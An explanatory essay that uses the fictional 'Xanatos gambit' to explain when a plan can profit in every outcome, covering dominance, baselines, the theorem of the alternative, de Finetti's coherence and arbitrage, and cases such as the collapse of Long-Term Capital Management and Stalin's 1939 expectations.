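# Can a plan profit from every outcome? Long-horizon strategy under uncertainty

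## What it means for a plan to profit from every outcome

"Xanatos gambit" is the popular name for a plan that benefits its maker however events turn out. It comes from David Xanatos, a villain in the animated television series *Gargoyles*, who often turns out in an episode's closing scene to have benefited from his defeat. *Xanatos Gambit*, an entry in TV Tropes, a volunteer-written wiki of storytelling devices, defines it as a plan "whose multiple foreseen outcomes all benefit its creator". Users of the wiki created the entry in 2006, according to *Xanatos Tag*, an article in the *Gargoyles* fan encyclopedia GargWiki.

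The episode "Leader of the Pack" shows the pattern. A team of villains called the Pack escapes, fights the gargoyles who are the heroes of the series, and loses. Xanatos had arranged the escape to give one member, Fox, a chance of early parole and to test a robot, so he lost nothing he cared about when the Pack was defeated.

People also apply the term to real life. The wiki's real-life examples include casinos, court rulings, baseball contracts and wars. These claims sound alike but mean quite different things. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when consequences are uncertain, has terms for distinguishing them.

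### Schemes that resemble it

Fans of the genre distinguish the Xanatos gambit from several other schemes. One is the Batman gambit, which TV Tropes' *Batman Gambit* describes as relying entirely on people doing what the planner expects. It fails if somebody acts out of character or the planner has misjudged them. Even a clever scheme is a Batman gambit if the people in it have any reasonable move that would ruin it.

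A gambit roulette is a plan that needs luck to succeed. TV Tropes' *Gambit Roulette* cites the film *Patlabor*, whose villain relies on a typhoon passing Tokyo Bay to trigger a computer virus. He kills himself more than a week before the storm arrives, and no forecaster could have predicted its path that far ahead.

In Xanatos speed chess, the planner keeps revising a plan as events unfold. TV Tropes' *Xanatos Speed Chess* contrasts this with the Xanatos gambit, which the planner works out so well beforehand that "there can be no failure, only degrees of success".

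All these schemes can look the same after a success, because in each case the villain has won and says he meant to. They differ in how he would have fared in the outcomes that did not happen, which a story rarely shows. TV Tropes acknowledges that many apparent roulettes could be Xanatos gambits whose other contingencies the audience never needed to hear about. The same difficulty arises with any real planner who has a good record but no written plan.

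### Outcomes, actions and payoffs

A table can show the unrealised outcomes. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes the format that has been standard since Leonard Savage's work of 1954. Each row is an action open to the planner, and each column is an outcome, meaning one complete way events can turn out, including whatever other people choose to do. (Thoma calls a column a "state" and uses "outcome" for the entry where a row and a column meet.) Each cell gives the payoff, a number for how good the result is for the planner.

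Suppose a trader can rent a seafront pitch for the summer, which will be either dry or wet. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, and zero is the payoff from not renting.

| Action | Dry summer | Wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| Sell postcards | +1 | +1 |
| Run a café | +5 | +3 |
| Sell ice cream | +6 | −2 |
| Sell umbrellas | −2 | +4 |
| Sublet the pitch | −1 | −2 |
| Leave the pitch shuttered | −3 | −4 |

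A gain is measured against a baseline, which by default is what the planner would have had without the plan. For a trader who has not yet signed anything, the baseline is zero. An action gives a guaranteed gain when its payoff beats the baseline in every outcome on a stated list. That is, u(a, s) > b(s) for every s on the list, where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in outcome s and b(s) is the baseline in that outcome. Postcards and the café both meet this condition. Ice cream does not, and a trader who chooses it is betting on a dry summer. If the trader has good grounds for that prediction, the bet has the structure of a Batman gambit, applied to weather instead of people. If the trader has no grounds for it, the bet is closer to a roulette.

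Every row of the table is a fixed plan that the trader commits to in spring. A policy is a rule that chooses each action based on what the planner has observed so far. If the trader can wait until June to see whether the summer is dry or wet before ordering stock, one policy is "ice cream if dry, umbrellas if wet". It earns 6 in a dry summer and 4 in a wet one, so it guarantees a gain even though ice cream and umbrellas each lose money in one kind of summer. This works only if the information is correct and arrives before the trader commits, and if waiting costs less than the 4 earned in a wet summer.

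The player option in baseball is a real example. According to TV Tropes, it lets a player either take an agreed salary for another season or decline it and look for a better deal, and he decides once he knows roughly what he is worth. Whether his form has improved or declined, he is at least as well off as he would be without the choice. TV Tropes gives this as the main reason teams rarely grant the option, since the club bears the cost.

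A policy and speed chess both respond to events, but a policy is set in advance. The trader can write the June rule down in April and check its payoff in each column, whereas a speed-chess player invents the response after the surprise. The improvised response may turn out just as well, but it carries no guarantee because nobody could have checked it beforehand. Xanatos falls somewhere between the two. In Entity and Greg (2001), an exchange on a fan site, a viewer suggested to Greg Weisman, the series' co-creator, that Xanatos made his plans up as he went along. Weisman disagreed: "He does adapt, but he also plans."

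### Why a guaranteed gain is not dominance

Among its real-life examples, TV Tropes mistakenly equates the gambit with what game theorists call a dominant strategy, a common error. An action is dominant if it is at least as good as every alternative in each outcome: u(a, s) ≥ u(a′, s) for every other action a′ and every outcome s. This test compares actions with one another, not with the baseline.

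An action can have either property without the other. Suppose a trader's only options are postcards and the café. Postcards guarantee a gain of 1 in either kind of summer. They are still the wrong choice, because the café dominates them, paying 4 more in a dry summer and 2 more in a wet one.

A trader who has already signed the lease but then fails to get a licence to sell anything can either sublet the pitch or leave it shuttered. Subletting pays −1 or −2, and a shuttered pitch pays −3 or −4, so subletting is better by 2 whatever the weather. Subletting is therefore dominant, and anyone in that position should choose it, even though it loses money in every outcome.

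A plan's dominance depends on which other plans are available, unlike a guaranteed gain, which depends only on the plan's own payoffs. The café is dominant if postcards are the only alternative. If ice cream is also an option, the café is no longer dominant, because ice cream pays 6 in a dry summer. The café still guarantees the same gain because its own payoffs have not changed.

The wiki's wording helps to explain the slip, because its entry says a dominant strategy gives the best possible result whatever the other players do, and "best possible" is easily mistaken for "good". The entry also says that minimax, a method game-playing programs use to choose moves, produces similar results, though it acknowledges that minimax may only reduce a loss. Reducing a loss is worthwhile, but it doesn't make a plan a Xanatos gambit, which has to profit from every outcome.

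### Better off than what?

Changing the baseline can reverse the verdict on a plan even if every payoff stays the same. Compared with the money in hand before signing, the unlicensed trader who sublets loses 1 or 2. Measured from the day after signing, doing nothing means leaving the pitch shuttered, so subletting gains 2 in both outcomes. Both calculations are correct, but they use different starting points for the plan. A planner who wants to look good will choose a starting point just after the mistake, which leaves its loss out of the result.

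A stricter baseline is the best that any alternative would have paid in the same outcome. The café makes money in every summer, but against the fixed plans in the table it falls short by 1 in a dry summer, when ice cream pays 6, and by 1 in a wet summer, when umbrellas pay 4. With this baseline, a guaranteed gain means beating every alternative in every outcome, which is the strict form of dominance. People probably confuse guaranteed gains with dominance because the two coincide under this baseline, although those who say that a plan cannot lose usually have a different baseline in mind.

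Competitors often care instead about their position relative to a rival. If the café next door makes 7 in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one, the trader's café trails by 2 in the dry summer and leads by 2 in the wet one, so it is no longer guaranteed to come out ahead. Conversely, a trader who loses 1 or 2 while the neighbour loses 3 or 5 gains on the neighbour in every outcome but is poorer in all of them. Many fictional villains seek this kind of relative gain by setting two enemies against each other and planning to finish off whichever survives.

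### How much the word "every" covers

The wiki's entry is inconsistent about which outcomes must benefit the planner. The opening definition refers to "foreseen" outcomes. Further down, "all the plausible outcomes" must help the planner, and a little later "all (or at least two)" of them must. The last version is far too weak, because a lottery ticket with two winning numbers would satisfy it.

The strongest claim is that a plan gains in every possible outcome, which implies that it gains in every foreseen outcome and every plausible one. The two weaker claims can cover different outcomes. The trader may foresee a storm that wrecks the seafront but dismiss it as implausible, or may never think of the storm, though any local fisherman would call it plausible. If such a storm would cost every stall 10, the café still guarantees a gain in dry summers and ordinary wet ones, but not in every possible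 summer. Whether it guarantees a gain in every plausible summer depends on whose judgement of plausibility is used.

TV Tropes gives a historical example from a French biography of Stalin. In 1939 and 1940, Stalin reportedly welcomed the war between Germany and the French-British alliance because whichever side won would be too exhausted to turn on the Soviet Union. That reasoning covers a victory by either side after a long war. Germany instead defeated France in a few weeks and kept most of its military strength. The wiki is a weak authority on what Stalin thought, but the plan it describes would profit only from the outcomes it covered, which did not include a quick German victory.

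No planner lists every possible outcome. Savage called a decision problem a "grand world" problem if it specified every eventuality that might bear on the choice, and Thoma notes that the table for such a problem becomes very large for any real decision. People work with coarser versions, and Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that this is rational to the extent that the planner has reason to think the full problem would have the same solution. A guaranteed gain requires more than that, because the café might remain the best choice once storms are in the table and yet no longer be certain to make money. Outcomes that nobody thought to list are even harder to plan for. TV Tropes, on plots that collapse, describes the surprise that the schemer "didn't know he didn't know", and *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 forum post, describes doubt about "what sort of consequences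 are even possible".

### Why the payoffs must come first

Even with the outcomes and the baseline fixed, a planner can still cheat by deciding afterwards what the payoffs were. The original Xanatos may be guilty of this. In the episode "The Edge", he fails to capture the gargoyles or find their new home. According to GargWiki, he still tested his new armour, recovered a valuable artefact called the Eye of Odin and made the city owe him a favour, and he ends the episode sure that he has not lost his edge. On the fan site Station Eight, Weisman wrote that such endings can be read as Xanatos bluffing: "He loses, but claims victory anyway."

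The endings had a practical purpose for the writers. In Entity and Weisman, a 2006 exchange, Weisman explained that villains who always lose become tiresome, and that the closing revelations kept both sides interesting. He also insisted on playing fair by having the clues in place from the start of the episode, so a viewer can go back and look for them. Unless somebody wrote down a real planner's aims in advance, there is often no record to check.

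Fortune-tellers use the omission as a technique. TV Tropes lists the "multiple outs" that self-described psychics use. One is a negative question, such as "You don't own a blue car, do you?" If the client says no, the psychic says "I thought not"; if yes, "I thought so." If a name means nothing to the client, the psychic predicts that it will later. The psychic can count any answer as a hit without knowing anything about the client, because the scoring happens after the answer.

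In an old puzzle, also on the wiki's list, a lawyer and his pupil each try to do this to the other. The pupil owes his fee when he wins his first case. He never takes one, so the lawyer sues him. The lawyer reasons that if he wins, the court will order payment, and if he loses, the pupil has won a case and owes the fee under the contract. The pupil reasons that if he wins, the court has excused him, and if he loses, he has still not won a case and owes nothing. They cannot both be guaranteed a gain, because whatever one gains, the other loses. Each applies the court's ruling to one outcome and the contract to the other, picking whichever favours him. If they had agreed beforehand whether the ruling or the contract settled the debt, at least one of the arguments would have failed.

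Thoma describes a more general form of the problem. Decision theory forbids circular preferences, such as preferring b to a, c to b, and a to c. But a person with such preferences can always say that the final a differs from the first, perhaps because it was compared with a different alternative, so the preferences are no longer circular. If people can always redescribe their options this way, the theory rules out nothing. Thoma reports John Broome's answer that some differences in description give no rational ground for a preference. The same answer applies to a planner who relabels "lost" as "lost, but learned something". The lesson may have been worth having, but the planner needs to show that it was worth more than the loss.

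Some planners go further and are pleased with whatever happens. TV Tropes gives the example of Izaya, a manipulator in the series *Durarara!!* who always seems to come out on top. Another character points out that Izaya loves watching people and will enjoy anything they do. His payoff is high whatever the outcome, but it would have been just as high if he had stayed at home, so his plans gain him nothing against the default baseline.

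Fixing the terms in advance can be simple. When the Westboro Baptist Church announced a protest against the comedian Lisa Lampanelli, she pledged $1,000 to a gay men's health charity for each protester who came. The protest went ahead and, according to TV Tropes, she gave $50,000. She lost money, but if she wanted either no protest or money for the charity, she got what she wanted. Anyone could check this because she had made the pledge before the protesters arrived.

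## When a guaranteed gain exists, and which outcomes it covers

The trader's café makes money on its own in both dry and wet summers. Ice cream and umbrellas each lose 2 in one kind of summer, but a trader who gives half the pitch to each, and earns half of each payoff, gains 2 in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one. Two actions that can each lose money can therefore combine into a plan that profits in both kinds of summer. Only some payoff tables allow this, and an exact test identifies them.

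### The theorem of the alternative

Write g(a, s) for the gain from action a in outcome s, which is its payoff minus the baseline: g(a, s) = u(a, s) − b(s). Suppose that the planner has finitely many actions, can hold any non-negative amount of each, and earns in proportion to the amount held. Suppose too that the list of outcomes is finite. Then exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some combination of the actions gains in every listed outcome. In symbols, there are amounts x(a) ≥ 0 with Σₐ x(a) g(a, s) > 0 for every s.
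- Some probability distribution over the outcomes gives every action an expected gain of zero or less. In symbols, there are probabilities p(s) ≥ 0, adding up to 1, with Σₛ p(s) g(a, s) ≤ 0 for every a.

Mathematicians call an either-or result like this a theorem of the alternative, and Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, collects about a dozen of them. George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, credited this one to the French mathematician Jean Ville. Paul Gordan had published a close relative in 1873, in which the planner can also hold a negative amount of an action, which means taking the other side of it, as a bookmaker takes the other side of a customer's bet. In Gordan's version the expected gains have to be exactly zero, because an action that loses on average would win on average from the other side.

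Ice cream has an expected gain of zero or less only if the chance of a dry summer is at most 1/4. For umbrellas, that chance has to be at least 2/3. No probability meets both conditions, so some combination of the two must gain in either kind of summer, as the half-and-half pitch does. Now suppose the landlord raises the rent by 2. Ice cream then pays 4 in a dry summer and −4 in a wet one, and umbrellas pay −4 and 2. If the chance of a dry summer is 0.4, ice cream loses 0.8 on average and umbrellas lose 0.4. Every split therefore loses on average at that probability, so none can gain in both kinds of summer. The 0.4 need not be a forecast of the weather, because any probability at which neither action has a positive expected gain rules out a guaranteed gain.

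### Why the theorem holds

The two statements cannot both be true. If they were, one could multiply each gain by the amount held and the outcome's probability, and add up the results: T = Σₐ Σₛ x(a) p(s) g(a, s).

- Adding over actions first gives T > 0, because the combination gains in every outcome and the probabilities add up to 1.
- Adding over outcomes first gives T ≤ 0, because no action has a positive expected gain and no amount is negative.

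Showing that one of the statements must be true is harder, but with two outcomes a drawing makes it plausible. Each combination is a point on a sheet of paper, with its dry-summer gain measured to the right and its wet-summer gain measured upwards. The combinations fill a wedge with its tip at zero. A guaranteed gain is a point strictly above and strictly to the right of zero. If the wedge contains no such point, you can draw a straight line through zero with the wedge on one side and the whole upper-right quarter of the sheet on the other.

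The slope of the ruler gives a weight for each outcome. Because the ruler does not cut into the upper-right quarter, neither weight is negative, and scaling them to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities. Every action lies on the ruler or on the side away from that quarter, so its expected gain under these probabilities is zero or less. With more than two outcomes, a flat surface called a separating hyperplane replaces the ruler, and Border proves several of the alternatives this way. Naiman and Scheinerman (2017), in *Arbitrage and Geometry*, instead derive Gordan's version from Farkas's lemma, a related alternative that Farkas proved in 1902.

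The amounts x(a) are things the planner holds at the same time. They are easy to mistake for the chances of picking one action or another. A trader who cannot divide the pitch might toss a coin between ice cream and umbrellas. The average gain is again 2 in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one, but the trader ends up selling only one of the two and may lose 2. (Tossing a coin does have a use against an opponent who is trying to predict the choice, which is the subject of the minimax theorem. *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* traces the best-known proof of it, from 1944, to Ville's work of 1938.)

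### Two bookmakers and a draw

Betting gives a cleaner example because stakes can be split. At decimal odds of 2.10, a winning bet returns 2.10 for each 1 staked, including the stake. Suppose one bookmaker offers 2.10 on the Reds and another offers 2.10 on the Blues. A bettor who puts 50 on each team gets back 105 whichever team wins. The table gives the profit or loss on a total stake of 100.

| Plan | Reds win | Blues win | Draw |
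|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on each team, both at 2.10 | +5 | +5 | −100 |
| 100 on the Reds at 2.10 | +110 | −100 | −100 |
| 100 on the Blues at 2.10 | −100 | +110 | −100 |
| 46.15 on the Reds at 2.10, 53.85 on the Blues at 1.80 | −3.08 | −3.08 | −100 |

Tossing a coin to choose between the second and third rows also makes 5 on average if one of the teams wins, but each time it either makes 110 or loses 100.

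If the odds on the Blues drop to 1.80, the guaranteed gain disappears. The stakes in the last row equalise the two results, and they lose about 3 whichever team wins. Any other split does better if one team wins and worse if the other does. With the theorem, we can rule out a guaranteed gain without trying any splits. Suppose the Reds have a probability of 0.46 and the Blues 0.54. Each 1 staked then returns an average of 2.10 × 0.46 = 0.966 on the Reds and 1.80 × 0.54 = 0.972 on the Blues. Both bets lose on average, so no combination of them can win for certain. Any probability for the Reds between about 0.444 and 0.476 would also work. When both odds were 2.10, no such probabilities existed, because each team would have needed a probability of 0.476 or less, and the two could not have added up to 1.

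Once the table includes a draw column, the first plan no longer guarantees a gain. If neither bet pays on a draw, the bettor loses all 100 when the match is drawn. In terms of the theorem, a probability of 1 on the draw makes every available bet a loser. The bettor could repair the plan by adding a third bet, on the draw, but only at odds of more than 21. The first two bets cost 100 and return 105 if either team wins, which leaves less than 5 to stake on the draw, and that stake would have to return more than the cost of all three bets. A bettor who had listed only "Reds win" and "Blues win" in the table would not find the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

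### Prices that nobody can exploit

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, used the same reasoning in 1931 to explain what a probability is. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023) translates part of the argument and supplies a modern proof. De Finetti wanted to measure the strength of a person's belief by the bets they would accept, but a single bet is a poor measure because it may reflect their attitude to risk. So he imagined a person who has to run a betting desk, quoting a price for each event and accepting bets on either side at that price. He called this person coherent if no competitor could combine the bets to win for certain.

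Suppose the desk buys and sells tickets that each pay 1 if an event happens. Its prices are 0.40 for "Reds win", 0.30 for "Blues win" and 0.75 for "somebody wins". A competitor buys the first two tickets for a total of 0.70 and sells the desk the third for 0.75. If either team wins, the competitor collects 1 and pays out 1. If the match is drawn, no ticket pays. The competitor therefore keeps 0.05 whatever happens. If the third price were below 0.70, the reverse trades would also guarantee a gain. Only a price of 0.70 prevents this, which matches the rule for adding the probabilities of events that exclude each other. De Finetti showed that a desk is coherent if and only if its prices obey the rules of probability. In *The uses of alternatives in economic theory*, Border (2020) derives this result from Gordan's alternative in a few lines by treating each ticket as an action.

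The argument depends on being able to both buy and sell bets. At odds of 2.10 and 1.80 on two teams, tickets that pay 1 if the team wins cost 0.476 and 0.556. These add up to 1.032, so the prices are incoherent if no draw is possible. A customer still can't guarantee a profit, because customers can buy the tickets but not sell them. The bookmaker sells them, and has a guaranteed gain if customers bet on both teams in the right proportions. De Finetti said that an incoherent person is sure to lose only to the extent that an opponent can exploit the mistake.

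Coherence also does not require prices to be accurate. A desk that priced rain in Bergen at 0.01 all autumn could be coherent, because although it would almost certainly lose a lot of money, the loss would not be guaranteed.

Finance theorists reached the same result in the 1970s, and Maggis quotes a complaint that they seldom credited de Finetti with being 40 years ahead. They call a guaranteed gain from inconsistent prices arbitrage. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats the two theorems as a single alternative, which one can read as a statement about beliefs or about prices.

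Naiman and Scheinerman illustrate the pricing version with a share that can take only two values tomorrow. Suppose the share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90, and that borrowing is free. A call option gives its holder the right to buy the share tomorrow at a fixed price, here 105, so it pays 15 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. Buying half a share with 5 of your own money and 45 borrowed pays the same: 60 − 45 = 15 after a rise and 45 − 45 = 0 after a fall. The option should therefore cost 5 too. If somebody will pay 7 for it, a trader can sell it, borrow 43, buy half a share and have 2 left tomorrow whether the share rises or falls.

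The corresponding probability of a rise is 1/3, which makes the share's expected value tomorrow equal to today's price of 100. Traders use these probabilities to work out prices, but Naiman and Scheinerman point out that they don't have the familiar meaning of relative frequencies.

The profit of 2 is guaranteed only if the share ends at one of the two listed values. If the share jumps to 150, the half share is worth 75, the option holder collects 45, and the trader loses 13 after repaying the loan. The trader also loses 13 if the share crashes to 60.

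Writers on finance also use "arbitrage" for something weaker than a guaranteed gain. Border counts as arbitrage any set of trades that never loses and gains in at least one outcome, so a free lottery ticket qualifies even though it will probably pay nothing. To rule out this kind of arbitrage, the probabilities in the theorem must be greater than zero for every outcome.

If the list of outcomes is infinite, a plan can gain in every outcome without guaranteeing any fixed positive amount. For example, it might gain 1 in the first outcome, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. De Finetti's rule forbids only a sure loss of at least some fixed positive amount, a weakness that *The fundamental theorems of prevision and asset pricing* discusses. His bookmaker could therefore take the losing side of this plan and still count as coherent.

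### Who pays for a sure profit

The bettor's 5 comes from the two bookmakers, who together take in 100 and pay out 105. Neither will necessarily notice anything wrong. The bookmaker who took the losing bet gains 50 and the other loses 55, and next week their positions may be reversed. Each bookmaker's odds would be reasonable if the other's were different.

But other bettors will find the gap too. They bet heavily on the Reds at one bookmaker and on the Blues at the other, and each bookmaker cuts those odds to avoid a large loss on a single result. Once both odds have fallen to 2.00, 50 on each team returns exactly 100 and there is no reason to bet. Naiman and Scheinerman say that arbitrage, like the tooth fairy, doesn't exist, but they allow that an opportunity might exist extremely briefly before investors' response removes it.

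Small gaps can last longer if they are not worth exploiting. According to *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022), if bets of a standard size can guarantee a profit of no more than some small amount, the prices still match a set of probabilities, with an error proportional to that amount.

A guaranteed gain doesn't always require somebody else's mistake. When customers buy coffee from the café, both sides are better off. But competition can still take the trader's share of the gain. If rival traders know that the café makes at least 3 in any summer, they will bid for the pitch, and once the rent has risen by 3, the café will only break even in a wet summer. The trader keeps the gain only if rivals can't copy the plan, for instance because the trader has a long lease, a licence they lack or a recipe they don't know.

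An obvious guaranteed gain that nobody has taken therefore deserves some suspicion. The planner may have an advantage that others lack, but it is at least as likely that the others have thought of an outcome the planner left out.

### Can a plan profit from disorder?

Another way to seek a gain in every outcome is to profit from upheaval itself. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, gave his 2012 book *Antifragile* the subtitle *Things That Gain from Disorder*. An option straddle is a simple example of what he had in mind. The buyer of a straddle buys a call, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put, which is the right to sell the same share at a fixed price. If both fixed prices are 100 and the pair costs 12, the buyer's profit is |S − 100| − 12, where S is the final share price.

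The buyer makes money below 88 and above 112, without having to guess which way the share will go. At 70 or 130 the profit is 18. Between 88 and 112 the buyer loses money, with the largest loss, 12, if the price ends where it started. So the straddle is a bet on a large movement, not a guaranteed gain.

The buyer does have a convex payoff, meaning that the average of the payoffs at any two prices is at least the payoff at the average price. If the share is equally likely to finish at 80 or 120, the buyer makes 8 either way. If it finishes at the average, 100, the buyer loses 12. The straddle therefore gains from disorder in the sense that wider swings around 100 help the buyer. But the buyer still loses 7 if the share finishes at 95 or 105.

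Taleb's claim is correct as a description of this kind of response to disorder, but it is a mistake to read it as a promise of profit. The seller of the straddle knows that shares move and charges for it, so the buyer profits only if the price moves by more than the straddle cost. A person who buys the same straddle for ten quiet periods, each ending at 100, loses 120. One period that ends at 150 earns a net 38, enough to cover the losses from about three quiet periods.

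The buyer can fill the gap between 88 and 112 with a second contract that pays when the share stays still. But if the market's prices are coherent, that contract will cost enough to wipe out the profit at some other share price, because otherwise the two contracts together would be an arbitrage. In extreme disorder, there is also a risk that the seller can't pay. At a share price of 250, the buyer would have a profit of 138 on paper but might not be able to collect it.

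### Outcomes missing from the list

Savage called a simplified decision problem a "small world". Each of its outcomes combines many outcomes of the grand world. The trader's "wet summer" covers both drizzle, in which the café makes 3, and the storm that costs every stall 10, in which the café loses 7.

The planner has to put one number in the cell for the whole bundle. If one wet summer in fifty brings a storm, the café makes 2.8 on average in wet summers. That average is sensible for deciding between the café and postcards, but a claim of guaranteed gain has to use the worst payoff in the bundle, −7. The claim is still false if only one wet summer in a million brings a storm, even though the average is then almost exactly 3.

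Other outcomes are missing from the list altogether. Adding them can destroy a guaranteed gain but never create one, because the plan must then profit in more outcomes. Adding actions has the opposite effect. Suppose the trader has thought of storms and can buy storm insurance that costs 1 and pays 10 after a storm. The insured café makes 4 in a dry summer and 2 in a wet one, with or without a storm, so the gain is guaranteed again.

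Economists who study unawareness distinguish someone who thinks a storm very unlikely from someone to whom the idea has never occurred. Only the first can say what they would pay for storm insurance. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that, under mild assumptions, the usual models of knowledge cannot represent the second person. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2006), Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper solved this by using several lists of outcomes, some more detailed than others. A person who reasons with a less detailed list is unaware of what the more detailed ones add.

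In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when a new outcome comes to light, the old outcomes should keep their relative likelihoods. A trader who gave dry and wet summers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and who now gives storms 0.05, should revise the other two to 0.57 and 0.38. This is a reasonable way to make room for a surprise, but the trader can't use it to work out beforehand how likely a surprise is or what it will cost.

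Further research does not always help either. TV Tropes describes a villain in *Digimon Frontier* who records every attack his opponents use and becomes immune to it. If they lose, he wins at once, and if they win, he is stronger for the next fight. They beat him with a combined attack that they discover by accident. Questioning them beforehand would not have revealed it, because they didn't know they could do it.

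### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included leading experts on the theory of financial markets. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) reports that the fund maintained its risk was similar to that of investing in the S&P 500 share index without borrowing. LTCM never claimed that it could not lose, but many of its trades looked close to arbitrage, and its collapse in 1998 shows that such trades can still lose heavily.

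A typical trade of this kind is a bet that two prices will converge. Suppose a fund buys a bond for 99 and sells a nearly identical one short for 100, borrowing it now and buying it back later. If both bonds end up worth the same, the fund makes 1 whether interest rates rise or fall. The gain is guaranteed on a list of outcomes that contains only "rates rise" and "rates fall".

The gain is also small, so the fund borrows to enlarge it. If the fund puts up 4 of its own money for every 100 of bonds, a gain of 1 is a 25 percent return. But the gap between the two prices may widen from 1 to 3 before it closes. The fund has then lost 2, half its capital, and its lenders want more collateral. The prices may still converge, but the fund benefits only if it survives until then.

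According to the Working Group, LTCM earned about 40 percent a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and just under 20 percent in 1997. At the end of 1997 it gave $2.7 billion back to its investors, which left it with $4.8 billion, but it apparently did not reduce its positions to match. By the end of August 1998 it had more than $125 billion in assets.

GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the investigative office of the US Congress, puts the fund's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, at 28 to 1. Leverage alone does not explain the collapse, since Lehman Brothers had the same ratio and Goldman Sachs had 34 to 1. The Securities and Exchange Commission told GAO that the securities firms' assets were less volatile, and the Working Group thought these firms might withstand turmoil better because they had more varied sources of income and funding.

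On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on some of its debt. Investors rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, so the gaps LTCM expected to narrow widened. The fund had $4.1 billion of capital at the end of July and lost $1.8 billion in August. It tried to cut its positions in September, but they were too large to sell without further losses, and its lenders were demanding as much collateral as they could get. On 23 September fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 percent of the fund. By GAO's figures, LTCM had lost almost 90 percent of its capital since January.

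Everyone at LTCM knew that price gaps could widen. The Working Group found that the fund had spread its trades across many markets but was making much the same bet in all of them, and that it misjudged a probability by underestimating the chance that the gaps would widen everywhere at once. Another failure was closer to unawareness. According to the Working Group, neither LTCM nor its creditors fully considered what would happen if the fund had to sell while buyers were disappearing, and LTCM's models underestimated the effect of the fund's own positions on the markets. A planner of that size needs to include the effects of its own trades among the outcomes it considers.

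A year before the crisis, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described much of the mechanism in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Textbook arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk. In practice, they argued, specialists do it with money from investors who judge them by their recent results. If a mispricing grows, the specialist loses money and investors withdraw their funds, so the specialist has to sell just when the opportunity is best. At LTCM the pressure came mainly from lenders and trading partners, and the fund had itself chosen to return capital to its investors. The effect was much the same, because the fund ran short of money when its trades offered the largest gains on paper.

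Competition removes guaranteed gains quickly when the profit is immediate and anyone can collect it. But Shleifer and Vishny's argument implies that a wrong price can last a long time if correcting it means surviving large losses first.

### What Stalin expected in 1939

The claim that Stalin expected to gain from the war in the west whichever side won has some support, though the evidence that fits it best is doubtful. In November 1939 the French news agency Havas published what it said was a speech he had given to the Politburo on 19 August. According to that text, Germany would become communist if it lost, and would be too exhausted to attack the Soviet Union for years if it won. Stalin publicly called the report a lie. Some historians have accepted the speech as genuine, but the Russian historian Sergei Sluch argued in 2004 that it never took place.

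The diary of Georgi Dimitrov, who led the Communist International, is a better source. Dimitrov recorded Stalin saying on 7 September 1939 that he saw nothing wrong with the capitalist powers fighting hard and weakening each other, and that the Soviet Union could manoeuvre between them. This suggests that he hoped to gain from a long war and meant to adapt as it went on, which is less than having a plan that profits from every outcome.

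Even the tidier version treats a quick German victory and an exhausting one as the same outcome, just as the trader's "wet summer" covers both storms and drizzle. Germany attacked France on 10 May 1940 and had an armistice by 22 June. Nikita Khrushchev, who was with Stalin when the news came, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin cursed the British and the French for putting up so little resistance. Germany invaded the Soviet Union a year later.

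## Opponents who choose their replies

The summer's weather doesn't depend on how much ice cream the trader has stocked, but an opponent can study a plan and choose the reply that hurts it most. The columns of the payoff table then stand for the opponent's replies. It is hard to justify assigning a probability to each column, because an opponent who learns which row the planner has chosen may switch to another column.

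### Winning strategies

In a game such as chess, a winning strategy is a policy that wins whatever the other player does. It guarantees a gain on a list of outcomes that contains every legal sequence of replies.

In noughts and crosses, you can look for a plan that beats every reply by working backwards. Suppose X holds three corners, O holds the centre and the fourth corner, and it is O's turn. X threatens to complete two sides of the board and O can block only one, so the position is won for X. One move earlier, X held two opposite corners, O held the centre and a third corner, and it was X's turn. That position is also won, because X can take the last corner. One move before that, O held only the centre and it was O's turn. Taking a corner loses, but taking the middle of a side leads to a draw if both play well, so that position is a draw.

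This method is backward induction. Starting from the finished games, one labels each earlier position by three rules:

- The player to move has a won position if at least one move leads to a position that is won for that player.
- The player to move has a lost position if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
- Any other position is a draw.

If the game must end after a limited number of moves, the labels eventually reach the starting position. So either the first player can force a win, the second player can, or both can force at least a draw. The argument requires two players with opposed interests, no chance, and perfect information, meaning both players can see everything that has happened.

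Textbooks call this result Zermelo's theorem, after a 1913 paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that many of them misdescribe the paper. Zermelo did not use backward induction or show that White can avoid losing. He was more interested in how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because a player who reached the same position twice could have played the later, quicker continuation the first time. Dénes König objected in 1927 that the opponent might also reply differently the first time. László Kalmár soon repaired the argument and stated the three-way result clearly.

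Nobody knows which of the three cases holds for chess. The theorem guarantees that the labels exist, but a player must know them to use them, and chess has far too many positions for anyone to work out every label.

### Forks

A chess fork is a winning strategy on a small scale. Suppose a white knight lands on c7, where it attacks the black king on e8 and a rook on a8. Black must answer the check, and White then takes the rook. If Black can capture the knight, the fork fails. A fork of a queen and a rook is less reliable, because the queen may be able to move away with check, giving the rook time to escape.

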